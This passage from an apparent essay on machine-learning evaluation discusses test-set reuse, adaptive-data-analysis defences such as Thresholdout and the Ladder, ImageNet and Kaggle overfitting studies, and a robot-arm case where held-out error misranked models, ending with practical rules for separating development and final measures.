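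Whiteson and colleagues propose testing agents on environments drawn from a distribution. In their open version, designers know the distribution and can practise on samples from it, but the evaluator draws new ones for the test. In one competition, for example, agents had to keep a helicopter hovering in wind of unknown speed, which changed from trial to trial. Procgen's generated levels follow the same principle. In the secret version, designers see only a fixed set of practice environments, not the distribution itself. ARC-AGI-3's use of private games is close to this.

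The secret version protects better when the public distribution is only a guess at real conditions, but it requires a neutral third party to run the tests. Whiteson and colleagues considered it practical for single competitions but probably not for comparisons over several years, because someone would have to keep the secret throughout.

Specialisation is overfitting only when designers adapt the algorithm to the test at the expense of the wider set of conditions that the test represents. If people want an agent for one kind of helicopter in one kind of wind, adapting the algorithm to those conditions is right.

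### Asking one test many questions

When new test cases are scarce, researchers have to reuse old ones. Dwork and colleagues showed the danger of this using pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data.

The simulated analyst kept a variable only if its correlation with the label had the same direction in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in each. About 500 of the 10,000 variables should pass this test by luck. The analyst then let 500 of the kept variables vote on the label, and measured an accuracy of over 63% on the same held-out examples.

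A short calculation reproduces this number. A variable that has passed the filter has an average held-out correlation of about 0.015. Over 500 variables, these small chance correlations add up to 7.6, while the random variation in the vote is √500 ≈ 22.4. The vote therefore leans towards the right label by 0.34 standard deviations, which makes it correct 63% of the time.

Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out data. For each question, it compares the result on the training set with the result on the held-out set:

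- If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points plus a little random noise, it returns the training result. The analyst learns only that the results roughly agree.
- If they differ by more, it returns the held-out result with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
- When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the noise experiment, this prevented the overfitting. In a second experiment, in which 20 variables did carry information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

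The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of overfitted questions stays below roughly the square of that size. In exchange, its answers are less precise and its budget is limited. With the constants in the proof, the formal guarantee would require about 70 million held-out examples for 1,000 questions, a budget of 10 and answers within 5 points at 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments and say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a more restrictive alternative that gives only yes-or-no answers.

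Competitions are a simpler case, because the leaderboard only has to show each team's best result. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a rule for this. When a team submits a new entry, the rule compares its error with the team's previous best. If the error is lower by a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, and the team learns only that the new entry did not improve by the margin.

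Without such a rule, a team can climb the leaderboard with no skill. It submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. On a leaderboard with 4,000 yes-or-no questions, 1,000 random submissions would produce a vote that appears about 61% accurate. On any other questions, the same vote would still be right half the time.

For k submissions and n test examples, this attack creates an error on the order of √(k/n) on an ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it hardly grows with the number of submissions. No leaderboard can do better than about √(log k/n). With the Ladder, however, teams cannot see small improvements, even real ones. A team can also get around the limit by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test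 data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings of a real contest on Kaggle, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. Only a few positions in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in the original contest.

### How much harm reuse has done

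In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested directly whether image classifiers had overfit to ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare classifiers for almost ten years. They built new test sets by following the original instructions as closely as they could, and ran old and new classifiers on them.

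Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test. But the ranking hardly changed, and the better classifiers lost less. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. If years of tuning had mainly exploited quirks of the old test, later classifiers should have gained less on the new test than on the old one.

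Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were slightly harder. When they chose the photographs that the most human annotators had matched to the label, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test instead of 12 points lower. They acknowledge that reusing the original test could have inflated every classifier's score by a similar amount without changing their ranking.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle gives entrants feedback on a public part of the test set and decides the winner on a private part. The two scores usually agreed closely, and even among the best submissions, any effect of overfitting was typically below 1 percentage point of accuracy. The few exceptions included one competition whose public test set had only 90 examples and another in which about 4,000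 examples came from just seven people.

The size of the tests explains much of this. Of the competitions scored by plain accuracy, the one with the most submissions had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples, so the standard error was at most 0.1 percentage points. Even if all the submissions had been equally good and independent, the luckiest would have scored only about 0.4 points too high. Deliberate attacks can inflate scores much more, but Blum and Hardt suggest that ordinary participants often act as if they were following the Ladder, checking only whether a new version clearly beats the old one.

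It is doubtful whether these findings carry over to reinforcement learning. A simulator can supply millions of test episodes, but they all come from the same few environments. For a claim about Atari games in general, the sample is 57 games, fewer than the 90 examples in that very small Kaggle test. Rankings also seem less stable, since Castro found that the order of DQN and Rainbow depends on which games researchers choose. Agents can also memorise more of their test, because they are often tested in the environment they trained in. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that agents with the best possible training reward can perform very differently in a test, and that adding randomness in the usual ways doesn't necessarily reveal the problem. But that study is about agents overfitting their training environments, not researchers reusing a test. A closer equivalent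 of the ImageNet study would be to make new games in the style of the old ones and train the published algorithms on them without further tuning.

### The robot that stayed still

A measure can be properly held out and still be a poor substitute for the canonical one. Cowling trained several models to control a cheap robot arm by imitating 12 to 200 recorded demonstrations, and held out another 25 for testing. The held-out error was the average difference between a model's predicted movements and the human demonstrator's. The canonical measure was whether the arm picked up a green ball and dropped it in a basket. Cowling tested 82 checkpoints this way, using 930 attempts on the real robot.

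The model with the lowest held-out error, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts, the worst result in the study. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never left its resting position. Testing on the held-out demonstrations could not reveal this fault, because the human in them always moved the arm sooner or later. The fault even improved the model's held-out error slightly, because most recordings began with a short pause in which staying still was correct.

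Removing these pauses from the training data raised the success rate in matched comparisons from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70. The held-out error became slightly worse, although the two errors were measured on different video frames.

The reversed ranking comes partly from how Cowling measured error. The study scored Diffusion Policy on its next 24 movements and another model on its next 100, and predictions further ahead are harder. But SmolVLA and π0.5 both used a span of 50 movements. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, while their success rates were 38% and 73%. Among attempts in which the arm started moving, they succeeded 71% and 73% of the time. The held-out error was therefore a useful indicator of how well the models carried out the task, but not of whether they would begin it.

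The choice among easily computed measures also mattered. As Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA trained, their held-out loss rose two- to fivefold, while the error in their actual movements stayed level or fell. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended each run after a tenth of the training.

The study tested one task on one robot, in dimmer light than in the recordings, and its models learned by imitation, not from rewards. But the blind spot is more general, because recordings contain the situations that the demonstrator's actions led to, while a working agent has to deal with the situations its own actions create.

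### A workable arrangement

Developers can limit most of these leaks with ordinary engineering:

1. Write the scoring rules before the first final test. They should cover the number of episodes, the time limits, the method of averaging, and the treatment of crashes, abandoned games and cheating. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much such a rule can matter.
2. Run the scorer as a separate program, with its own copy of the environment, on a machine that the training process cannot write to. Training hands over a checkpoint and cannot change the scorer, the test cases or the recorded results.
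3. Keep a development measure for everyday decisions and a final measure for the report, with different seeds, levels or opponents. *AlphaStar Unplugged* did this in part, with one bot for tuning and six further opponents in the final test.
4. Fix the number of final tests in advance and keep a record of all of them. If the team uses a final result to change the design, that test becomes a development test, and the next version needs a new one.
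5. Check automatically for overlap. Cowling's scoring program refuses to run if a held-out demonstration appears in a model's training data.
6. Report the final result even when it is lower than the development score, along with the number of candidates and training runs.

The development measure can be easy to run, but the team should sometimes check it against the canonical one. If the two rank systems differently, as they did for the robot arm, the team needs a different development measure.

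### What separation costs

Retesting the winning checkpoint takes little compute when a simulator is available. If 100 checkpoints each play 200 development games, a final test of 2,500 games adds one eighth to the number of evaluation games and measures the win rate to within about 2 percentage points. Repeating the training takes far more compute, because five runs need five times as much as one. For the largest systems, developers may be able to do only one run. They can then make a well-supported claim about that network, but not about the method that produced it.

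Tests with people or real robots are slow. Outsiders cannot inspect private tests, so faults like those in SWE-bench Verified may go unnoticed for longer. Splitting a small set of tasks into two parts also makes both measurements noisier. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of 8 percentage points with 40 tasks and 11 with 20.

There are also good reasons to let the canonical measure influence training. In the example of the ten checkpoints, choosing by measured win rate brought a real gain of 5.4 points, which developers would lose if they ignored wins until the end. AlphaGo trained directly on the result of the game because that was what its designers wanted and it was easy to compute. When the agent will work only in the environment where it trains, and the measure fully captures the goal, developers can optimise the measure as much as they like. They then need new episodes only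 to measure the chosen agent's true performance.
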